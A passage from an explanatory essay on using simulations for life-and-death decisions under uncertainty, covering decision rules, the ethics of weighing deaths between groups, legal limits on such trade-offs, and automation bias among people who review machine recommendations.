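Minimax regret is less pessimistic, since it counts only the deaths that a better choice would have prevented. Its weakness is that the ranking of two options can depend on a third that nobody chooses. Suppose a planner proposes sheltering everyone in a stadium. The expected deaths are four under the 10% model but 40 under the 20% model, which also predicts a higher surge that could flood the stadium. The largest regret is 16 − 4 = 12 for evacuating now, 15 − 4 = 11 for waiting, and 40 − 20 = 20 for the stadium. The stadium ranks last, but adding it to the list has moved waiting ahead of evacuating.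 An official who uses this rule should therefore check who drew up the list of options and whether the advice changes when one is removed.

### Robust decision making

These rules all start with a list of models and end with one recommended option. Robust decision making starts with a plan and looks for the conditions in which it would fail. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, designed it for *deep uncertainty*, which exists when the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or the probabilities. It has four steps:

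1. **Set up the decision.** The people involved agree on goals, options and uncertainties. The invented county might aim for no more than 25 expected deaths, and list the chance of a hit and the number of road deaths as uncertain.
2. **Generate cases.** Analysts run the model on hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without first deciding which is most likely.
3. **Find out when each plan fails.** Statistical software looks for the conditions that separate success from failure. With the county's original death counts, waiting misses the goal if the chance of a hit is above 16.7%, while evacuating misses it only above 32.5%.
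4. **Weigh the trade-offs.** The group considers changes that would make a plan succeed in more cases, and what those changes would cost. They then return to the first step, and repeat the process until they settle on a plan.

The most useful question for an official in a hurry is what someone would have to believe to prefer the other option. If the evacuation would kill 12 people, the county would have to believe the chance of a hit is below 10.9% to prefer waiting. If it would kill 20, the break-even chance rises to 18.2%. Two experts who disagree over whether the chance is 15% or 25% may still agree to evacuate if they both expect 12 road deaths.

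Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, used this approach on a dispute about American terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress guaranteed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large attacks, and by 2007 it had to decide whether to renew the law. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that, without the law, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. The RAND researchers varied 17 assumptions across thousands of runs and found that the most important were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. Renewal saved taxpayers money across a wide range of both. If the two agencies had assumed almost any level of compensation above zero, they would have reached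 the opposite conclusion.

The method also encourages plans that change as new information arrives. RAND tested a Californian water agency's 25-year plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about climate, costs and how well the agency could carry out the plan. In 120 of them, total costs were at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. High costs came from a combination of less rain, less water soaking into the ground and a larger effect of climate change on imported water. Reviewing the plan every five years, and correcting it if the gap between supply and demand grew too large, cut the number of high-cost cases to about 30. The agency chose to combine this approach with some early investment in recycling and storage, which cut the number to 25.

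The county could also wait until Tuesday and order a hurried evacuation only if the storm is then certain to hit. This adaptive plan leads to 18 expected deaths under the 20% model and 9 under the 10% model, fewer than evacuating now in both cases. But if the hurried evacuation leaves 110 people dead instead of 90, the plan leads to 22 expected deaths under the 20% model, two more than evacuating now. The plan also assumes that Tuesday's forecast will be certain, which real forecasts rarely are. The county should therefore test how fast it can evacuate before it relies on this option.

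These examples are good evidence that the method can expose a decisive assumption, but weaker evidence that it leads to better decisions. Both come from RAND's account of its own work and measure money, and neither compares the outcome with what would have happened under another method. The 200 cases cover a range of assumptions that nobody has weighted by likelihood, so 120 failures among them do not imply a 60% chance of failure. Picking a plan because it fails in the fewest cases in effect gives every case the same weight.

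*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still describes the aim as better decisions instead of better predictions. For slow problems like climate change, a group has time for several rounds of analysis. Two days before a hurricane, the county would probably have time for only the break-even calculation and a few variations.

### Matching caution to the stakes

Roussos and colleagues offer one answer to Jeffrey's question about when to be very cautious. Under their *confidence approach*, which adapts earlier work by Brian Hill, the range of probabilities that a decision-maker has to consider depends on how much is at stake:

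1. Start with a best estimate of the probability and build wider and wider ranges around it. Each range contains the one before.
2. Sort the ranges into levels of confidence, such as low, medium and high. People can be more confident in a wide range than in a narrow one inside it, because the wide one excludes less.
3. Rate how important the decision is, for example from 0 to 1 according to the worst thing that could happen.
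4. Use a standing policy on caution to find the level of confidence that a decision of this importance requires.
5. Take the narrowest range at that level and apply a decision rule to it, such as the worst-case rule.

Their worked example is an insurance policy that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year. The insurer's ten invented models give probabilities from 0.61% to 0.92%, with a weighted average of 0.72%. That average makes the expected payout $720. The price must also cover $5,000 for the capital the insurer holds in reserve, so the minimum price is $5,720.

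The insurer starts with the best-scoring model's figure of 0.70% and widens the range by adding the other models in order of their scores. Ranges that use up to four models have the lowest level of confidence, those that use five to eight have the middle level, and those that use nine or ten have the highest. The insurer first planned to start the highest level at eight models, but the modellers had doubts about the eighth model because it was built for another region. The insurer moved the boundary so that no decision would depend on that model.

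The insurance policy would be the insurer's whole business, but no lives depend on it, so the insurer rates the stakes at 0.75. At that rating, its rule on caution requires medium confidence. The narrowest probability range with medium confidence is 0.68% to 0.76%. A higher probability is worse for the insurer, so the worst-case rule uses 0.76%, which gives a price of $5,760.

Insurers told Roussos and colleagues that they often multiply the average probability by some factor for safety. Doubling it in this example would raise the price to $6,440. When 20 policies share the cost of capital, the price is much lower, but doubling adds the same amount. The minimum prices are then $970 with the average, $1,010 with the confidence approach and $1,690 with doubling. The confidence approach still depends on judgements about importance and caution, but the company makes them openly and can apply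 the same ones to its next decision.

The approach is harder to use when both options can kill people. Suppose the invented county's best estimate of a hit is 5%. Evacuating would then lead to 14 expected deaths and waiting to 7.5. Because lives are at stake, the county's policy requires a high-confidence range, which runs from 1% to 12%. At 12%, the expected deaths are 16.8 from evacuating and 18 from waiting, so the worst-case rule favours evacuating. By following the rule, the county would accept 6.5 more expected deaths, on its best estimate, to guard against the worst case.

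The answer also depends on which uncertainties the analysts include. If they also include a range of 6 to 25 deaths from the evacuation itself, the worst case for evacuating rises to 25 + 4.8 = 29.8 deaths, and the rule favours waiting. A county that examines the uncertainty in the storm but not in deaths on the roads will therefore tend to evacuate too often. A higher price is the cautious choice for an insurer, but evacuating and waiting can both lead to deaths.

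Roussos and colleagues acknowledge that building the ranges is the main unsolved problem. If the models are too poor, even the widest range they support deserves only low confidence, and a high-stakes decision then needs a wider one. In the extreme, the range runs from 0% to 100%. Under the worst-case rule, the county would then evacuate for every storm, whatever the models' results, because 52 deaths are fewer than 150.

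### Can modellers just report the probabilities?

The medical-device standard's rule that stronger proof is necessary when a mistake could do more harm has an older counterpart in philosophy. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that it applies to all of science:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
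3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, so scientists make value judgements as scientists.

Rudner wrote that we need much more confidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists were, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought they were sure enough.

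Jeffrey rejected the first step. He thought scientists should give probabilities and leave acceptance to the people who have to act. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor who vaccinates children needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet who vaccinates monkeys. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. If the scientist gives a probability instead, each can apply their own standard.

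Decisions about the same storm can also call for different probability thresholds. The invented county should evacuate if the chance of a hit is above 10.9%, while a boatyard might move its boats at 3% and a school might cancel a concert only at 40%. A forecaster who says "it will miss" instead of giving the probability is in effect making all three decisions, and probably making at least one of them badly.

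Rudner had already considered this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 15% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 15%, and so has still made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that the objection was serious and might even be fatal to his own view. Rudner's argument seems weaker than it first appears, because a forecaster can report a range, or say how firm the 15% estimate is, without treating any of it as settled.

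*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) made a stronger case by looking at what happens before scientists have a probability to report. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted a different number of tumours each time. In the last review, seven experts could not agree on how to classify the growths and decided by majority vote.

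A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, and calling them all cancer has the opposite effect. For a given set of slides, reducing one error increases the other. Regulators used the results to set limits on pollution. Blinding the pathologists to the dose would not have fully solved the problem, because the livers of rats on the two higher doses showed visible damage.

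Scientists also had to choose how to interpret the results. Some assumed that dioxin causes no cancer below a certain dose, while others assumed that the risk shrinks with the dose but never disappears. Countries that adopted the first assumption allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that adopted the second. Scientists couldn't tell from the data which assumption was right, because a study with 50 rats per dose can't detect a 1% rise in cancer. Officials who receive only the final estimate of risk can't apply their own values to choices like these.

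Douglas argues that when the evidence leaves a choice open, and a wrong choice could foreseeably hurt people, scientists have to consider that harm. She doesn't claim that values can show what is true, and she agrees that wanting something to be true is no reason to believe it. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument has flaws but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that they have to make value judgements for practical reasons.

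Simulations involve many choices of this sort. For example, the chance of a hit was either 20% or about 25%, depending on whether the simulated storms that the tracking program lost had died out. Whoever picks one figure takes a risk on the county's behalf. Following Jeffrey's advice, the analyst can report both figures and the assumption behind each. Analysts can't do this for every choice in a program like CovidSim, the British epidemic model, which has 940 parameters. Modellers have to choose most of these values themselves, so they should report the choices that could reverse the recommendation.

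They should also report any safety margin they add. Suppose a model estimates a 6% chance that the storm will hit, and a modeller doubles it to 12% to be safe. Officials see 16.8 expected deaths for evacuating and 18 for waiting, so they order everyone out. With the original 6%, they would have seen 14.4 for evacuating and 9 for waiting. If the 6% was right, the hidden margin leads to over five more deaths on average, and the officials can't correct for it because they don't know it is there.

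## Which deaths may be weighed against which

A total of 20 expected deaths doesn't show who is likely to die. Suppose the invented county's analysts break down their totals and find that all 12 evacuation deaths would be among the 2,000 care home residents.

### The care-home residents

Each resident has a 0.6% chance of dying if the county evacuates and a 0.3% chance if everyone waits. The other 98,000 people are much safer if they leave.

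| Invented example | Expected deaths, care-home residents | Expected deaths, everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate everyone | 12 (0.6% each) | 8 (0.008% each) | 20 |
| Everyone waits | 6 (0.3% each) | 24 (0.024% each) | 30 |
| Residents shelter, the rest leave | 6 (0.3% each) | 8 (0.008% each) | 14 |

The third option, which was missing from the original list, leads to fewer deaths than either of the others and leaves neither group worse off. Some staff would have to stay, but even if 400 did, and each faced the same 0.3% risk as the residents, that would add only 1.2 expected deaths. The table also shows that moving the residents protects nobody else, because the other 98,000 people face the same risk either way.

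Real evacuations have killed frail people in this way. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, more than 50 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died during or soon after evacuation, according to *Loss of life after evacuation* (Tanigawa et al., 2012). *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura et al., 2013) reports that the death rate among residents of five homes was about 2.7 times as high after evacuation as before, though it did not rise detectably at one of the homes. The way staff move residents and the care residents receive on arrival therefore seem to matter a great deal.

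Hurricanes provide closer evidence. *To Evacuate or Shelter in Place* (Dosa et al., 2012) studied American nursing homes in the path of four Gulf Coast storms and estimated that evacuation raised a resident's chance of dying within 90 days by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points. For 2,000 residents, even the lower estimate would mean 54 more deaths than sheltering in place, so the invented figure of 12 may be too low.

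Sheltering can also be deadly. During Hurricane Katrina in 2005, 35 people drowned at St Rita's nursing home near New Orleans, whose owners had decided not to evacuate. In 2017, 12 residents of a Florida nursing home died from the heat after Hurricane Irma cut the power to its air conditioning. The county's 0.3% figure would be far too low for a home on low ground or one without a generator that can run the cooling.

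Suppose the county can't use the third option, because most care staff would leave with their own families once an order went out. It then has to choose between 20 expected deaths and 30, and the option with fewer deaths doubles the risk to the residents.

### Should the numbers count?

Most people think that a rescuer who can't save everyone should save the larger group. Taurek (1977) argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* that the numbers alone give no reason to do so. In his example, six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin, which gives all six a 50% chance, and he would do the same if the choice were between David and 50 others.

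He has two main arguments:

1. **The argument from permission.** If David owned the drug, he could take it himself without wronging the other five. A third person who cares about David as much as David does may make the same choice on his behalf. So no one has a duty to save the five, unless they have a special obligation such as a contract.
2. **The argument from loss.** People say that five deaths are worse than one, but Taurek asks for whom they are worse. Each of the five would lose his own life, as David would, and no one would lose five lives. If six equally valuable objects were in a fire, Taurek would save five of them rather than one, because five are worth more to him. But he cares about a person's death because of what that person loses.

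In *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), Parfit replied to both. David may save himself because people may give some priority to their own lives. A stranger who loses nothing either way can't use that excuse. Taurek's view also implies that a rescuer may save one stranger's arm instead of another stranger's life, which Taurek accepts but few others would.

Parfit replies to the second argument that fifty headaches in one person's life involve more suffering than one, although the person never feels all fifty at once. If suffering can add up without anyone feeling the total at one moment, he sees no reason why it can't add up across different people. He also rejects the idea that saving the larger group shows unequal concern, arguing that more people count for more because each person "counts for one."

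Parfit has the stronger argument about whether a total makes sense. But even a true total may not give the people who lose a reason they should accept, and Taurek's best example illustrates this problem. A volcano threatens an island where most people live in the north and a few in the south, and a coast guard captain has one ship. Taurek accepts that the captain may have a duty to sail north if all the islanders agreed in advance to save as many people as possible. They could all have agreed to this if nobody knew where they would be during an eruption, because it gave each of them the best chance of rescue. But if some already live in the south and know that the ship will always go north first, they don't get an equal share of the policy's benefits.

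The care-home residents are in much the same position as the southerners. They already know that the evacuation makes them less safe, so the county can't tell them that it improves their chances. It could say that they would have agreed to the policy years ago, when they didn't know whether they would ever live in a care home. That answer is reasonable if the county adopted the policy then and applies it consistently, but much weaker if officials think of it two days before the storm.

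Tossing a coin between evacuating and waiting would lead to 25 expected deaths, five more than evacuating. Parfit grants that there is some reason to give everyone an equal chance, but thinks that saving five people rather than one matters more. He adds that a coin toss only transfers bad luck from some people to others. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, denies that we must choose between counting people and valuing equal chances. One compromise is a lottery in which each side's chance depends on its size. In the county, the option that is better for the residents would then win only 2% of the time. Expected deaths would be 20.2, only slightly more than with evacuation, but a 2% chance would be little comfort to the residents.

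### Scanlon's tie-breaker

T. M. Scanlon tried to show that a rescuer should save the larger group without adding up anyone's losses. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he defended *contractualism*, the view that an act is right if it follows principles that no one could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so five people can't combine their objections into one large one. This rules out the usual argument for saving the five, and Scanlon offered another:

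1. If there is one person on each side, their claims are equally strong and balance each other.
2. Now add a second person to one side. If the rescuer still treats the claims as tied, the new person's presence has made no difference.
3. That person can object that the rescuer has given their life no weight. The person on the other side can't make the same complaint, because the rescuer did weigh their claim, and another claim balanced it.
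4. The extra person should therefore break the tie, and the rescuer should save the larger group.

Michael Otsuka, another philosopher, objected that this still counts a group's claims together, because the extra person's claim is decisive only once someone else's claim has balanced the one on the other side. Others have pointed out that the extra person could also make a difference by improving their side's odds in a lottery, so the original argument doesn't show that the larger group should always win.

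The argument has a more practical limit for people who use simulations, because it works only when the competing claims are equally strong. Evacuating instead of waiting raises each resident's risk by 0.3 percentage points, while waiting instead of evacuating raises everyone else's by about 0.016 points. If these increases in risk are what people may object to, each resident's claim is about 18 times as strong as anyone else's, so the argument does not apply.

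### Risks before the storm, deaths after it

A separate dispute is whether increases in risk are what matters. An *ex post* view compares what people end up suffering, while an *ex ante* view compares the risks they face before anyone knows the outcome.

Johann Frick defends the *ex ante* view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains and criticises it using Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they all receive the same vaccine. There are three to choose from:

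- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, and each child's outcome is independent of the others'.
- Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children in full health but is certain to fail for 1,000 whose names are known.

With Vaccine 2, some children will almost certainly die, probably about 1,000. On the *ex post* view, Vaccine 1 is the right choice because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. But suppose there were only one child. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, Vaccine 1 is worth 8 to her and Vaccine 2 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so anyone who cared only about her would choose Vaccine 2. The same reasoning applies to each of the million children, so Frick concludes that Vaccine 2 is justifiable to all of them. He still rejects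 Vaccine 3, because the 1,000 named children have nothing to gain from it. According to Rüger, Scanlon first took the *ex post* view but has since changed his position and credited Frick.

On Frick's view, the invented county should wait, even though it would expect ten more deaths. Evacuating would add a risk of 3 in 1,000 for each resident, while waiting would add a risk of about 1 in 6,000 for each of the others. Each resident therefore has a stronger complaint than any of the others, and on this view the county should act on the strongest complaint, however many people have weaker ones.

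But if the analysts had never broken the deaths down by group, Frick's view would favour evacuating, even though the storm and the roads were the same. Each of the 100,000 people would appear to face a 0.02% risk from evacuating and a 0.03% risk from waiting, so evacuating would seem best for everyone. Rüger thinks the *ex ante* view gives too much importance to this kind of ignorance, and gives the example of 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will either kill the one in the weakest box or injure the other 25, leaving each of them at 9.5 on a scale where full health is 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, both views favour saving her. If the glass is painted over, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weakest box. Each hostage's expected health is then 9.62 if the villain kills and 9.52 if the villain injures, so the *ex ante* view favours letting the villain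 kill. Rüger doesn't see why painting the glass should change which option is right.

Frick's partial reply is that officials may act without knowing who will be harmed if finding out would be unreasonably expensive. The county could not use this excuse, because its program already records who dies in each run and the breakdown would take minutes. On the *ex ante* view, then, analysts have no defence if they don't look for losers they could easily find.

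The *ex post* view also has difficulty with the storm. Someone may die under either option, so the strongest complaints look equal, and Scanlon's tie-breaker would favour evacuating, which has fewer expected deaths. But waiting has an 80% chance of killing nobody, so this treats a complaint that may never exist like one that certainly will. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a general dilemma. If people may object because of actual outcomes, most public policy is hard to justify, because almost every policy harms someone. If only expected outcomes matter, it is unclear how contractualism differs from adding up costs and benefits. Fried (2012) is harsher in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, arguing that many contractualist principles are disguised forms of aggregation and that the rest would forbid all ordinary activity that puts others at risk.

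Suikkanen proposes a version of contractualism that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. This seems closer to what officials need, because a county that looked only at risks would have trouble explaining why it owes anything to the families of residents who die. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the *ex ante* view, which considers only risks, can't show why the victims of a permissible risk should receive reasonable compensation.

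### People with names and people in statistics

People will often spend far more to rescue a trapped miner than they would have spent on safety measures that prevent several deaths. The miner is an *identified* life, while the people the safety measures would save are *statistical* lives, because no one will ever know who they were. Health services face the same problem. *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*, a chapter by Frick, examines whether there is a moral reason to treat people who already have AIDS even if spending the money on prevention would save more lives.

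Frick's *ex ante* view gives such a reason. A patient who will die without treatment has far more at stake than any one person in a prevention programme, which may lower each person's risk only slightly. The invented county is a less extreme case, since the added risk falls on 2,000 residents and the benefit is spread over the other 98,000.

*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* gives a different reason for favouring identified victims. Only actual people can have the kind of objection that matters in contractualism, so a position that we know someone will occupy should take priority over one that may be empty. In the simulation, 12 people die in every run with an evacuation, while waiting leads to deaths in only a fifth of the runs. This argument would therefore support waiting, even though no one can name the 12.

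Both arguments have an awkward consequence as simulations improve. Suppose a better model used medical records to identify the 12 residents who would almost certainly die on the road. The expected deaths would still be 20 and 30, but each of the 12 would now have a far stronger complaint. If that complaint is enough to rule out the evacuation, it rules it out whether the evacuation would save ten other people or ten thousand. The practical response is to use the information to protect those 12, for example by leaving them in a hospital that has staff and power. If that is impossible, it is hard to believe that identifying them should outweigh any number of deaths elsewhere.

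### Causing a death and failing to prevent one

The evacuation order would lead to the 12 deaths, while the storm would cause the deaths from waiting. Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. *Taurek's Three Arguments*, a set of university teaching notes, explains the distinction with two cases from the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the first, a doctor has a scarce drug that can save either one patient or five, and Foot thinks the doctor should save the five. In the second, the doctor could save five patients by killing one person for his organs. Foot thinks this is wrong because the duty not to harm him is stronger than the duty to help the others.

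The county could include this in its score by assigning a weight of m to each death it causes and a weight of 1 to each death it fails to prevent. Evacuating then scores 12m + 8 and waiting scores 30, so the county should evacuate only if m is below 22/12, or about 1.8. Anyone who thinks that causing a death is twice as bad as failing to prevent one should prefer to wait.

But this weight would be hard to justify here. The doctor in the second case needs the man's death, or at least his organs, to save the others. The county doesn't need anyone to die, and it moves the residents partly to protect them from the storm. It also has a duty to protect its people, so it can't treat waiting as doing nothing. The distinction matters more if staff move residents who have refused to go or can't consent. In those cases the county itself puts them on the road, and it should have a better reason than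 the simplicity of a single order for everyone.

### Where the law limits the arithmetic

In some decisions, the law forbids officials from choosing an option just because fewer people would die. A German law that took effect in 2005 allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked aircraft if it was about to be used as a weapon against people on the ground and there was no other way to stop it. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power on 15 February 2006. It held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers and crew as mere objects in an operation to save others, which would violate their right to life and human dignity. The court also found that the federal government had no constitutional authority to use the armed forces in this way.

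The court rejected the argument that the passengers would die anyway, because human life has the same protection however long it is likely to last. It also doubted that officials could know enough, citing a pilots' association's evidence that people on the ground can rarely be sure what is happening on board. A simulation that gave 150 expected deaths if the plane was left alone and 90 if it was shot down would not have changed the ruling, because the court didn't object to the calculation. It said that shooting down a plane with only attackers on board would not violate their dignity. It left open whether someone who shot down an airliner without legal authority would be guilty of a crime.

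The ruling doesn't make an evacuation illegal in Germany just because some residents may die in it, since the county would not be killing them to save others. But if officials did decide to kill people deliberately, they could not defend the decision by saying that the victims were old and had few years left to live.

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had to apply similar principles to software. Its 20 rules, published in 2017, prohibit a car's program from choosing between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable. The commission also ruled out offsetting one victim against another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the rules, people who create the risk must not sacrifice those not involved. A 2021 German law on autonomous vehicles likewise bars weighing human lives by personal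 characteristics.

The commission forbids offsetting but allows programming that reduces injuries. Its explanation for this apparent contradiction is close to the *ex ante* view. If a program lowers everyone's risk equally, each road user has a reason to want it before anyone knows who will be hit. The members did not fully agree on this point. The condition that everyone's risk falls equally would not be met in the care-home case, where the evacuation lowers the risk for most people but raises it for a group that officials can identify.

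The law of war allows some attacks that are expected to kill civilians. Article 51 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This test, called *proportionality*, compares civilian harm with military advantage but provides no common measure for them. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh them the same way.

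A ranking by total expected deaths can therefore favour an illegal plan. Suppose one plan would kill 5 civilians and 40 of the attacker's own soldiers, while another would kill 30 civilians and 5 soldiers. The second has fewer deaths, 35 against 45. But the law doesn't add soldiers and civilians together, and the second plan's legality depends on whether 30 civilian deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage expected from the attack. Lawyers disagree about how far the attacker may count its own soldiers' safety as part of that advantage. The Protocol also requires an attacker to choose, from several targets that offer a similar advantage, the one expected to endanger civilians least. A planning program should report civilian deaths, the attacker's losses and the military aim separately, because a single score hides the comparison that the law requires.

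### How the United States put weights on lung patients

The American lung rules, unlike the law of war, do set an exchange rate between different claims. These were the maximum points, out of 100, when the new system started in March 2023:

| Factor | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying without a transplant | 25 |
| Likely survival after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 when joining the list | 20 |
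| Blood type, height and immune sensitivity, which make a match harder to find | 15 |
| Distance and travel | 10 |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 |

These weights combine several of the views in this dispute. The system favours patients who would gain the most years, through points for survival after a transplant, and patients closest to death, through points for urgency. Points for blood type and height are meant to give a fairer chance to people who are harder to match. A child receives 20 points, four-fifths of the maximum for urgency. The new system gives equal weight to survival without a transplant and survival after one, whereas the old score gave the former twice the weight.

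People had to choose these weights because the simulations could not determine them. The transplant network asked patients, donor families and professionals to compare its goals in pairs and say which mattered more. Its lung committee used their answers and the simulation results to propose the weights, which the network's board approved in December 2021. The approved weights for distance and for the balance between survival before and after transplant matched one of the six simulated alternatives.

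The simulated alternatives had 36% to 47% fewer deaths on the waiting list than the old rules. The fall observed in the first year was 29%, but this figure also counts patients who left the list alive because they had become too sick, so it is not directly comparable with the simulated ones.

The wrong prediction about the transplant rate is easier to explain, because the program replayed the patients and donors of 2018 and 2019 and so could not show the effect of an increase in donor lungs. American hospitals performed about 3,000 lung transplants in 2023, up from about 2,700 the year before. A larger supply would also have reduced deaths on the list, so some of the 29% may not be due to the weights.

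The average also hid that patients with blood type O lost out. They can receive lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs can go to patients of any blood type. Within months of the change, the network found through its monitoring that type O patients were getting fewer transplants than expected, and in September 2023 it gave them more points. Like Taurek's southerners, these patients knew in advance which group they belonged to, and a fall in total deaths could not have shown them that the rules were fair.

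## Reviewing a recommendation before acting on it

The transplant network was able to correct its new rules six months after they took effect, by giving type O patients more points. A county can't correct an evacuation order months later, so someone has to find any mistake before the county issues it. Most organisations that use decision-support systems rely on a person to approve each recommendation before they act on it. This protects people only if that person is able to notice a serious error and stop it.

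### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to check the recommendation, some information from outside the system under review, the authority to refuse, and confidence that they won't be punished for refusing. The approval form can stay the same even when the reviewer loses one of these.

Reviewers are short of time because faster software gives them more to review. In the Air Force's DASH-2 trial, AI tools wrote ten plans within seconds. Reviewing each plan for two minutes would take 20 minutes in total, longer than the staff took to write three by hand. The organisation must therefore give up either most of the speed or most of the review.

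It is hard to find out how long reviewers get to check a recommendation in war. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, write that Israeli forces in Gaza used AI to cut decision times from minutes or hours to seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think that early reports that operators had only seconds to judge targets from Lavender, an Israeli system, were probably wrong.

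American Patriot missile crews lacked independent information in 2003, when their batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and identification. The British inquiry into one of them, the loss of a Tornado jet, found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Much of the crew's communications equipment had not arrived, so they had no wider picture of the airspace to check the system's identification against, and a second display fed by the same radar would not have given them one.

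The Patriot crews had formal authority to hold fire, but Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice favoured the automated settings. Paperwork requirements can also limit authority. If the invented county's duty officer can accept a recommendation alone but needs the governor's signature to reject it, she will accept some recommendations she doubts.

Penalties can discourage staff from overriding a recommendation. In 2023 the medical news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the health insurer UnitedHealth, had set staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. Former employees said they could be disciplined or dismissed for missing the target. The company said the algorithm was only a guide. Even without a formal target, officials have a reason to follow a model, because they can blame the software if it is wrong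 but are personally responsible for a mistaken override. Requiring a written reason for either choice would at least make both take the same effort.

*Autonomous Research Agents (2026)*, a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that a record of accepted and rejected outputs looks the same whether or not the reviewer thought about them. One way for an organisation to find out whether reviewers are checking is to plant faults during drills. Suppose the invented county's analysts slip five faulty recommendations into a set of 100. A reviewer who approves all 100 is right 95% of the time without catching any of the faults.

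### Experiments with bad advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should lead the user to reject it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it can erode a user's control over a system. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* treats it as the chief danger of human-machine teamwork in military settings.

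Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how far people would follow worthless advice. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a simulated missile. The robot had described itself as able to process images but fallible, but it disagreed in half the rounds regardless of whether the participant was right.

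| | 135 students, in person | 423 adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire that their first answer implied, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Random advice could push the online group below 50% because a random adviser who disagrees with someone who is right 65% of the time is right only 35% of the time. Anyone who always gave way would drop to 35%. Over all the rounds, accuracy fell by less than the table suggests, roughly 9 points for the students and 12 for the online group, because the robot agreed in the other half and people then almost always kept their answer.

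The robot's agreement was also harmful because it carried no information but raised confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale among people who kept their answer. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their identification in 68% of disagreements with a humanoid robot and 65% of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box.

The participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They were unsure of their own answers, and nobody told them after each round who had been right, so they had no good way to discover that the robot's advice was useless. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show that people defer more to machines than to other people.

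Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds to look at each picture. Most participants then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.

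A well-trained human was the most persuasive adviser, but when the adviser was still in training, people followed the algorithm more often than the human. On average, people changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This rate isn't comparable with Holbrook's because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them.

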